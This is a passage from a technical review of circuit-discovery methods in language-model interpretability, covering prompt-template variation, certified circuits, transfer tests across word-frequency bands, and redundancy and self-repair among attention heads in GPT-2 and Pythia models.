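Circuits of a fixed size do worse on these prompts partly because of division by a small number, but Wu and colleagues found that the scores are also distributed differently. When the model's response is weaker, the scores of the top edges shrink more than the rest. For instance, the scores of the top hundred edges might total 9 on a strong prompt and 1 on a weak one, while the scores of all the others total 1 and 0.6. The top hundred would then hold 90% of the total on the strong prompt and 63% on the weak one. Wu and colleagues call this selective contribution scaling, and the correlations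 behind it mostly held across templates in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

The choice of prompts affects estimates of sparsity. A dataset of prompts on which the model strongly prefers the right answer will tend to concentrate the scores in fewer components than one that includes prompts where the preference is weaker, even if the circuit is the same.

Wu and colleagues consider the variation between prompts largely harmless. They recommend averaging before dividing, as the original IOI study did, so that prompts with a weak response get little weight. This deals with the extreme scores, but probably not with all of the variation. In Miller's results, scores varied widely even within the middle half of the prompts, and tiny denominators are unlikely to produce values near the middle.

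### Worst-case prompts

An average can also hide failures. If a circuit's KL divergence from the full model is 0.01 on 99 prompts and 5 on the hundredth, the average is about 0.06, which looks fine. An adversarial test searches for prompts like the hundredth, and Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso ran one on the IOI circuit in 2024. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the circuit can fail systematically on certain types of input, and some of these inputs are quite ordinary.

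If the full model handles a prompt and the circuit doesn't, some components outside the circuit matter for that prompt, contrary to the premise that none do.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report results in *Certified Circuits* that support the same conclusion. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small on ordinary IOI sentences, then tested them on sentences that insert a distraction before the gift, with one person looking around a school while the other talks about a snack. Accuracy peaked with 30% of the edges on the ordinary sentences and 80% on those with the distraction. On Greater-Than, accuracy peaked at 4% both with and without a similar change. The size at which accuracy peaks is a crude measure, since a gain on one or two prompts can shift it a long way, but the difference between 30% and 80% is large enough to take seriously.

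### One circuit per template

If templates differ, the obvious remedy is to stop averaging over them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* analyzes prompts individually and groups similar ones into families. In the example with components A, B and C, separate circuits for the two templates would correctly rank A first for one and B first for the other.

A small circuit for one template supports a claim only about that template. The components that matter for the whole task are the union of the circuits for all templates, which may be much larger. Wu and colleagues' objection also applies, since no list of templates is complete. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Circuits would then match tasks by definition, but tasks would depend on the scoring method and its settings, which change the circuit as much as the prompts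 do.

### Consensus over repeated runs

Another remedy is to run the search several times and keep only the edges that most runs select, which removes edges selected by chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who repeated each search three times, recommend this as a practical way to find the stable part of a circuit.

Voting across runs can also remove edges that matter. In the network from the first section, any three of the twelve heads are enough. If the search returns a different three each time, every head appears in about a quarter of the runs, so a majority vote rejects all twelve and leaves an empty circuit. Voting keeps parts that have no substitute but tends to discard interchangeable ones, so a consensus circuit may look sparser than the computation it is meant to describe.

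### Certified circuits

Anani and colleagues turn the vote into a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability $p$, independently of the others, and run the search on what is left.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge is selected.
3. Keep an edge if the evidence shows, with 99.9% confidence, that it is selected in more than a share $\tau$ of such runs. Reject it if it is left out equally consistently. In all other cases abstain, which also leaves the edge out of the circuit.

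The guarantee covers up to $r$ edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt, and

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all $r$ edited prompts, and the search then runs on the same prompts as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore change an edge's selection rate by at most $1 - p^r$. If the rate started above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq 0.5$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

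For IOI, the paper uses $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$, which gives $r = 9$. Nine edits can lower a selection rate by at most 0.37, from 0.9 to 0.53. The edge keeps its majority, but it could miss the 0.9 threshold if the whole procedure were rerun on the edited dataset. The proof therefore shows that the majority decision is unchanged, which is slightly less than the paper's theorem claims.

Anani and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers (two ResNets and a vision transformer). The only language model they tested was GPT-2 small, using 100 prompts for each of three tasks: IOI, a harder version of IOI with longer prompts, and Greater-Than. On new prompts of the same type, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with fewer edges. On IOI they used 12.9% of all edges compared with 30%, and on Greater-Than 1% compared with 4%. The researchers used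 only images in their main test of whether a circuit keeps its structure when the search is repeated on a different kind of data.

The largest guarantees for GPT-2 small, between 42 and 59 edits, come from setting $p = 0.99$. With 100 prompts, each run then keeps one prompt on average, and more than a third of the runs would keep none unless the procedure redraws empty sets. The certified circuit is therefore closer to the result of a vote among single prompts than to an average over a dataset.

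A guarantee that holds for up to 59 edits doesn't cover a new template, because rewriting every sentence replaces all 100 prompts. The guarantee also concerns only the stability of the selection, so a search algorithm that returned the same arbitrary edges for every dataset would get a perfect score.

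## Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits can contain different edges and still perform the same computation. So if two sets of prompts give circuits that share few edges, the network does not necessarily have two mechanisms and use one or the other depending on the prompt.

### Two paths that each suffice

In a two-head version of the twelve-head network from the first section, heads A and B each write 1 in favour of the right answer, and the output is capped at 1. The path through A and the path through B share no edges, so their Jaccard overlap is 0, yet either path alone produces the full output on every prompt.

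These two circuits are structurally different because they contain different edges, but they behave the same way on the same prompts, so they have no functional difference. The example also shows non-uniqueness, meaning that more than one circuit passes the researcher's test.

A search algorithm can make such a network look specialised. Suppose the cap is slightly soft, so that cutting off one head increases the divergence a little, and ACDC tests A first with a threshold of 0.01. On prompts with common words, cutting off A adds 0.009 to the divergence, so ACDC removes A and then has to keep B. On prompts with rare words, cutting off A adds 0.011, so ACDC keeps A and can remove B if that adds less than 0.01. The search then finds one circuit for common words and a completely different one for rare words, although either circuit works on both kinds of prompt.

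A cross-condition transfer test can expose this. The researcher runs each circuit on the prompts that produced the other one:

| What the heads do | Edge overlap | Path A on common words | Path B on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head handles all words | 0 | Works | Works |
| A handles only rare words, B only common ones | 0 | Fails | Fails |

### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran transfer tests on a copying task. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word. In a shorter version, *A B C D … A B C* should continue with *D*.

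The rule doesn't depend on which words are used, so the experimenters could vary how common the words were without changing the task. They drew all 16 different words in a prompt from one of four bands, defined by how often a word occurs in the models' training text. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the bands in proportion to word frequency. All the words were lowercase single tokens, and the bands had matching word lengths. To make the corrupted prompt, the experimenters replaced the five repeated words with other words from the same band.

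The study ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh sets of prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits. It set each model's threshold using the control condition and kept it fixed for all the bands. The four larger models solved at least 92.9% of the prompts in every band. The smallest solved between 30% and 67%, so its results are weaker evidence about copying.

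The circuits passed the usual checks. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band, and removing any circuit reduced accuracy to at most 0.44%.

Circuits for different word-frequency bands had a mean overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Circuits for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits contained 3.2% of the edges for the rarest band and 2.5% for the most common, but no size difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

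Little of this difference between word-frequency bands reflects specialisation, because circuits from the same band differed almost as much. In the largest model, mean overlap was 0.385 for two extractions from the same band and 0.366 for extractions from different bands. The gap was statistically reliable in every model but never larger than 0.032, so most of the structural variation has nothing to do with word frequency. The variation also made almost no difference to performance, as circuits tested on another draw from their own band kept between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy.

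### Edges that work on every band

Bayat Makou's group then sorted edges by the number of conditions whose circuits contained them. Edges found in all five conditions form the universal core, which by itself kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest.

If the remaining edges were specialised, adding one band's edges to the core should help mainly with that band. To measure this, let $\Delta_b$ be the gain in accuracy on band $b$ from adding that band's specific edges, and $\Delta_{b \to b'}$ the gain on another condition $b'$ from adding the same edges. With five conditions, the transfer efficiency is

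$$TE(b) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{b' \neq b} \Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_b}$$

A value of 1 means the added edges help all bands equally, and 0 means that, on average, they help only their own band. The values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, where the edges added 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others. The same number of random edges added 1 to 3 points.

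It is unclear which edges the experimenters added. The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition and reports elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing. Yet in all five models, the gains in this test equal the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. The experimenters may therefore have added every edge outside the core, including those shared by two, three or four conditions. If so, the test shows that whole circuits transfer well but gives less evidence about edges unique to one band.

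Edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. These sets still varied somewhat from band to band, but their overlap in the largest model was 0.66, nearly double that of the full circuits.

The universal core also contains the heads expected for copying, namely previous-token heads and induction heads that use their output to find the word that followed the earlier occurrence. In the largest model, all 25 heads that strongly attend from the final position to the target word belong to the core. These shared heads are better evidence of a common mechanism than accuracy is, because they relate to how the circuits find the answer.

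### Losses on rare words

Transfer differs between the two directions, which the average figures do not show. The next table groups the two rarer bands together and the two more common bands together, and averages the paper's accuracies (in per cent) for circuits on their own band.

| Model | Rare words, own circuits | Rare words, common-word circuits | Common words, own circuits | Common words, rare-word circuits |
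|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 90.1 | 86.1 | 93.7 | 91.8 |
| Pythia 410M | 96.1 | 91.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Pythia 1B | 92.0 | 83.4 | 93.6 | 92.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 82.9 | 71.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |

Circuits found on rare words work nearly as well on common words as the circuits found on common words, or better. Common-word circuits lose between 4 and 11 points on rare words, so "interchangeable" is too strong a word for the two kinds. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word ones. The results are still consistent with a single mechanism that needs more of its edges when the words are rare.

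The researchers decoded the residual stream after every layer and found that the prediction also settled later for rare words than for common ones in all five models. The delay grew from less than a tenth of the network's depth in the smallest model to more than a quarter in the largest. Its cause is unclear.

### Swapping internal states between bands

An interchange intervention is activation patching in the full model, so it doesn't depend on ACDC. The interventions between bands patched the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another, and succeeded if the model then produced the first prompt's target. At the best layer, they succeeded at least 94% of the time in the four larger models for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps within a band and between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

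This evidence is weaker than it seems. In the three smallest models, the best layer was the last one, where a swap has to succeed whenever the model had solved the first prompt. In the two largest models, the best layer was two layers before the end, and a successful swap there still doesn't show how the earlier layers found the target. The interventions show that the bands share a format for the answer late in the network, which is compatible with different ways of computing it.

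### Could the tests have found two mechanisms?

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one, so Bayat Makou's group tested a case with two known mechanisms. They trained small four-layer transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. One cue tells the model to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence, as in the main task, and the other tells it to ignore the rest of the context and answer from a memorised table.

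Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Tests that did not use ACDC showed that, in six of those seven, ablating attention heads in layers 1–3 harmed only copying and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers harmed only the memorised answers.

ACDC circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21 in these models, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions under the same rule. Transfer was almost perfect within a rule, but between rules accuracy fell to 58% on a two-answer choice and transfer efficiency was −0.06. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when one depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms that use similar attention heads would be harder to distinguish.

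The transfer test could also have missed small differences. By the paper's estimate, it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on a circuit's own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Even this estimate treats the comparisons as independent, although many share circuits and prompts.

With resampled values as the baseline, the test found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute to the baseline itself. With zeros, the added edges raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points in the three largest models, too little for one band to benefit noticeably more than another. With means, the advantage in those models was larger than with resampling, at 5 to 7 points, but too variable to be significant. A small real specialisation therefore remains possible.

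EAP-IG, another scoring method, gave similar results. Its circuits overlapped with the ACDC circuits by only 0.28 to 0.60, and their advantage on their own band did not exceed 4.6 points at any size. But at the size of the ACDC circuits, EAP-IG circuits recovered at most 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, so the best evidence from EAP-IG comes from circuits up to five times as large.

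### A second task

To test whether the result was specific to copying, the researchers repeated part of the study with subject–verb agreement. They used prompts such as *The curtains near the scaffold*, varied the frequency of the nouns, and extracted another 75 circuits. The main comparison used three frequency bands with matching word lengths.

Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%. The edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered between 99.6% and 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy on average. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits extracted repeatedly from one band. Circuits did significantly better on their own band only in the 410-million-parameter model, where the advantage was 1.9 points.

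Two patterns from the copying task did not recur. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the common-noun circuits transferred better than the rare-noun ones. This suggests that the losses on rare words are specific to the copying task. The researchers did not repeat the interchange interventions, so the agreement results are based only on edges and accuracy.

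### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

All of these accuracies come from edge-level evaluation, which leaves only the selected edges intact and gives every other edge its corrupted value. Source-level evaluation is more lenient because it leaves all of a component's outgoing edges intact if at least one of them is selected.

In Pythia 1.4B, the graph has 80,581 edges leaving 409 sources (the embedding, 384 heads and 24 MLP blocks), an average of 197 per source. If a circuit used one edge from each of ten sources with the average number of edges, an edge-level test would leave ten edges intact, while a source-level test would leave nearly 2,000.

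In that model, the universal core's accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, an inflation of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the inflation was 22 points. These figures are for the core, which is deliberately incomplete. A full circuit in Pythia 1.4B had an average accuracy of 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add only about 12 points.

Source-level evaluation can therefore make a circuit look sparser than it is. A paper might report a circuit of a few hundred edges with a high faithfulness score when the subgraph that was scored was many times larger. Source-level evaluation can also hide differences between circuits, because two circuits whose edges start from the same components are identical at source level even if they share no edges.

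### Every valid circuit in a toy network

Researchers can find several working circuits in a language model but can't list all of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

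One study tested every subgraph of a network with everything else removed, and 85 subgraphs gave the right answer every time. For each of these circuits, it found an average of about 536 ways to assign every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. Neurons counted as a match only if swapping their values between inputs changed the network's output in the same way that swapping the intermediate values changed the algorithm's. They tried two algorithms for XOR, and both matched perfectly, in 159 places in total.

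As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but it did not clearly fall further beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

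These counts overstate the number of distinct explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a circuit has few chances to fail. The search also accepted circuits that only add harmless edges to a smaller valid circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why. They doubt that choosing the sparsest circuit would solve the problem, because an explanation with one extra node may be just as good.

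XOR also shows a limit of transfer tests. A circuit can compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". A circuit that uses either formula would pass every test on the other's inputs, because the outputs are identical. Good transfer therefore shows that circuits can replace one another, but a researcher has to look inside them to show that they run the same algorithm.

The implications of non-uniqueness for economical computation depend on its source. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish between an unstable search, a network with several minimal subgraphs that meet the same criterion, and a network that really maintains several independent pathways. Their results support the first two and are compatible with the third. In all three cases, an edge outside one circuit may belong to another that works just as well, so its absence is not evidence that the network doesn't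 use it.

### Frequency bands and templates

The copying results do not necessarily contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that different templates activate distinct circuits, because the two studies changed different things. Wu's group changed the template and compared edge scores and overlap. Bayat Makou's group kept the template, changed the frequency of the words, and also measured transfer.

The evidence that circuits differ in structure is stronger for templates than for word frequency. The circuits for some agreement templates shared almost no edges, whereas changing the frequency band lowered the overlap by only a few hundredths. An unstable search is unlikely to explain such a large difference between templates, but the difference is still only structural.

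One result from the copying study comes closer to a change of template. In Pythia 160M, removing the ten words between the target and the repetition gave circuits that overlapped with the original ones by 0.54. The reported transfer efficiency was 96.7%, but this is again an average, and the loss occurred in only one direction. The original circuit scored 88.9% on the short prompts, higher than the 82.7% of the circuit found on those prompts. The short-prompt circuit scored only 80.4% on the original prompts, where the original circuit scored 92.4%.

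To decide between the two readings, a researcher could extract several circuits for each template and evaluate all of them, at edge level, on every template. Each score would need to be compared with the scores of a newly extracted circuit for the tested template and a circuit with no edges. If circuits from another template did as well as newly extracted ones in both directions, the templates' circuits would be interchangeable, and the low overlap would be due to the search or to redundancy. If they did no better than an empty circuit in either direction, the case for separate mechanisms would be strong. If performance dropped in only one direction, that would suggest that one template requires all the computation the other does plus an extra step, such as carrying a noun's number forward to the end of the sentence.

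## Redundancy and backup components

If two circuits can replace each other, so can some of the components inside them. Removing a component that has a working substitute changes little, so scores based on testing one component at a time can be misleading. A computation spread across many components can look sparse, or a component that is in use can look unused.

### Either head or both

Noising and denoising give different results in two cases: when either of two heads is enough (A or B) and when both are required (A and B). The table shows how much noising lowers the output and how much denoising raises it, for a network that outputs 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on its corrupted counterpart.

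| | Noise A | Noise B | Noise both | Denoise A | Denoise B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Noising both heads has an effect of 1 in both versions. The effects of noising each head alone add up to 0 when either head is enough and 2 when both are necessary. The interaction between the heads is the joint effect minus this sum, so it is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

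Suppose the logit difference is 10. One head with no substitute supplies 1, and nine pairs of interchangeable heads supply 1 per pair. Noising each head separately gives the first head a score of 1 and the other 18 a score of 0, so only one head in 19 appears to matter. A faithfulness test would expose the mistake of treating that head as the whole circuit, since it produces only a tenth of the logit difference by itself.

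Running both noising and denoising patches helps recover redundant paths that standard searches omit, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that Hang Chen and colleagues did this in 2025. But some heads are missed by both patches. If the network needs any two of three heads, noising one has no effect because the other two are enough, and denoising one has no effect because one head isn't enough. All three heads then score 0 in both directions, although together they produce the whole behavior.

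### How a backup hides a working head

A backup component may be only partly active until the component it replaces is removed. For example, a head might add 3 to the logit difference while its backup adds 1, with the backup's contribution rising to 3 when the head is removed.

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| Head | 3 |
| Backup | 3 |
| Both | 0 |

Noising gives the head and the backup a score of 1 each, even though the head supplies three quarters of the output. The two scores add up to only half of the output.

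This compensation is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it with the head's direct effect, which is how much the head's own output raises the logit of the right token, leaving aside anything later components do with it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

When the example uses the logit difference instead of the logit, the output changes by −1 and the head's direct effect changes by −3. Self-repair is therefore 2, which is also how much the backup rose.

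If the backup had added 0 at first instead of 1, removing either component alone would have changed nothing, and both would have scored 0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component as long as no other component is removed, because the two can have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone.

A dormant backup is consistent with the claim that the network computes economically, because it contributes nothing in the unaltered run and is only spare capacity. In the twelve-head network from the first section, by contrast, every head does the complete job on every clean prompt. A removal can be harmless in both cases, so to tell them apart a researcher has to examine what the substitutes write in the unaltered run.

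### The backup name movers

The best-known backup components are in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads at once to check whether they had missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path-patching search with those heads still knocked out, and labelled the eight heads with the largest direct influence as backup name movers.

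Only four of these eight backup heads behave much like name movers in the intact network. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the giver's first mention, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Most of the backups' contribution therefore appeared only after the removal, but 0.57 was already present in the intact network, and a circuit without the backups would leave it out.

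To test whether the rise matters, the experimenters removed the name movers but froze the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This confirms that the backups account for some of the repair, although the drop is only about half of their 1.11 rise. Other components may have compensated for the freezing.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative name movers, which are not backup heads. When the name movers are removed, the negative name movers have less to suppress, so they lower the right answer's score by less. The paper finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

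Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups come from dropout during training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout can't be the whole explanation. They ablated entire attention layers during factual recall and found that another layer compensated, even in language models trained without dropout.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

IOI sentences and factual prompts are narrow tests, and removing a whole layer is a large intervention, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia 1B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and focused on the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest.

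Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. Across tokens, it ranged from almost none to more than the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction.

Rushing and Nanda conclude that a few components are so much more important than the rest that even a large fractional error would rarely change which ones a researcher selects. This is plausible for heads that lose a third of their score, but the name movers lose nearly all of theirs when tested together, and components near the cut-off can be wrongly selected or excluded.

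In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig showed that individual attention heads can be ablated with little loss of performance. Those heads may still have been active before they were removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may explain some of these harmless removals, and active duplicates would produce them too. Head pruning can therefore show that a smaller network is good enough, but not how much of the original network contributed to its output.

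One proposed reason for self-repair is what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many components each read the current prediction of the next token and improve it. Several heads could move the name, and the first to do so also signals that the name has been moved. If that head is missing, there is no signal and a later head moves the name.

Consistent with this account, the backup heads move names on other kinds of text in the intact network, and they start doing so on IOI prompts if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. If the account is right, a component that is a backup for one task may be active in another. However, Rushing and Nanda also report, from informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such backups.

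### Is self-repair an artefact?

Ablation puts the network into states that real prompts may never produce, so some apparent repair could be a side effect of the intervention. The clearest evidence is that heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B also show self-repair, even though no other head or MLP block in this architecture reads their output.

The cause is the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger:

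$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, because the 2% change in scale offsets almost two fifths of the head's contribution.

The baseline affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the remaining stream was scaled up on 91% of tokens with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as only a rough guide. (Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

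Another mechanism, called anti-erasure, works like the negative name movers. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. When a head was removed from Llama 7B, a single neuron often made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt.

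Neither normalisation nor anti-erasure requires a backup, meaning a component that takes over the job of the one removed. Normalisation distorts a head's score even when the head has no substitute. With anti-erasure, the score of 0.3 is a fair measure of the head's net contribution, but it hides the fact that both the head and the neuron were active.

The IOI backups seem to be of this last kind. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks heads by how much more their removal changes the output once the name movers have been removed. With the normalisation factors held at their clean values, the backups retained about 80% of this increase, and the ranking separated them from other heads better, scoring 0.983 instead of 0.941 (0.5 is chance).

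They also tested whether any equally severe damage would produce the same response. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets gave a ranking score of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, even if no natural prompt causes that loss.

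### Removing a whole community of heads

If heads have substitutes, one remedy is to remove the substitutes too. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, a different Wang from the author of the IOI study, uses the weights alone to decide which heads belong together. For a head that writes to the residual stream through a matrix $W$ and a later head that reads through a matrix $R$, the coupling is

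$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The coupling is 0 if the later head can't read anything that the earlier one writes. For randomly oriented heads, $C^2$ averages one over the length of the stream vector, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

Wang kept the 1,051 unusually strong connections out of 28,512 in GPT-2 small and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the connected heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contains the network's five strongest induction heads, measured by how much they attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

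The copying test uses a block of 128 random tokens followed by the same block again. A network that can copy predicts the second block much better than the first. The induction gain is the fall in average loss from the first block to the second, which is 12.4 nats in GPT-2 small. The next table shows the percentage of this gain that disappears when Wang fixes different sets of heads at their mean outputs. The control columns show medians over five random sets.

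| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Control, matched by layer | Control, matched by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
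| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

The five induction heads account for between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, while the whole community accounts for at least 86%. (A value above 100% means that the network predicted the second block worse than the first.)

Removing a fifth of a network's heads could stop it copying just by damaging it generally, so the experiment has two kinds of control. One has the same number of heads in each layer as the community. The other has the same total number, drawn only from heads outside the community. Removing either kind does almost no harm in GPT-2 small and medium, so the result for those models is convincing.

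The comparison is weaker in the other models:

- In GPT-Neo, random heads do nearly as much damage as the community, and Wang presents this model as a caveat rather than as evidence.
- In Pythia 2.8B, the community holds more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so no separate set can match it layer by layer. Half of the control's heads come from the community itself, which may be why it destroys 90.5% of the gain. The size-matched control destroys only 2.9%, but it doesn't rule out that the affected layers matter more than the community.
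- In GPT-2 large, the controls destroy a fifth or more of the gain, and removing the community raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. Much of the damage is therefore not specific to copying.

Wang takes the parts not adding up as a sign of redundancy. A breakdown of the community in GPT-2 small supports this only in part. Removing head 4.11, which is also a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, reduces the gain by 1.9%, and removing the 24 other members that aren't induction heads reduces it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 reduces it by 72.9%. Heads that can replace each other would produce this pattern, and some of the 24 may also pass on which token came before.

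The five induction heads and the other 25 members show the opposite pattern. Their separate effects add up to 133.7%, more than the 94.7% for the whole community. Some excess is inevitable because the loss can hardly go far beyond 100%. But when only the other 25 are missing, the network loses most of its ability to copy even though the induction heads are intact. Copying therefore seems to need both groups, which makes sense if the induction heads use the others' outputs.

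The 13.5% itself is not clearly different from general damage. One of the five random sets matched to those 24 heads destroyed 36.1%.

GPT-2 medium is the most striking case for redundancy. Ablating its five strongest induction heads has little effect on copying, but 75.4% of the gain depends on the rest of their community. Wang doesn't report what the other heads wrote before and after the ablation, so the experiment can't show whether they copied all along or only took over afterwards. Many heads in the community may also play no part in copying. Removing the community shows that something in it is necessary, but not that the community is sufficient or that all its heads are needed.

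### The cost of scoring groups and interactions

Without a good guess about which heads belong together, a researcher would have to test combinations, and their number grows quickly. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small:

| Sets to remove | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 |
| Pairs | 10,296 |
| Groups of four | 17,178,876 |
| All subsets | about $2 \times 10^{43}$ |

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, removing the three name mover heads and one backup means removing four heads at once, so testing pairs is not enough. Even for the finished 26-head circuit, a full completeness test would require 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues only sampled them.

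*Conditional Co-Ablation* reduces the cost by asking a narrower question. The researcher supplies a set $\mathcal{S}$ of components to remove, and the method scores every other component $u$ by how much its effect grows:

$$\text{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\mathcal{S}} - z_{\mathcal{S} \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

$z_M$ stands for the logits after removing the set $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. If the change in output were used instead of $\mathcal{E}$, the backup that rises from 1 to 3 would score 3 − 1 = 2.

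With the three name movers as $\mathcal{S}$, this takes two evaluations for each of the other 141 heads plus two shared ones, or 284 in total. The paper proves that the change in a component's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set. For three removed heads there are seven interactions: one for each single head, one for each pair and one for all three. The method gives only their total, but it doesn't have to measure them separately.

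The ranking of the IOI backups scored 0.941 when computed after removing the name movers, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed without removing them. Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by a similar procedure, so this result is less surprising than it seems. A wider test of twelve cases, covering four kinds of heads, compared the scores with how much of the repair disappeared when the experimenters froze each candidate. The rank correlation was positive in eleven of the twelve cases but averaged only 0.12.

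Removing the name movers affected a circuit without the backups differently from the full model. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding heads chosen by a cruder score, based only on the size of each head's effect after the name movers are removed, reduced it to 0.18, even though removing those heads had quite different effects from removing the known backups. A circuit can therefore pass this test with the wrong components in it.

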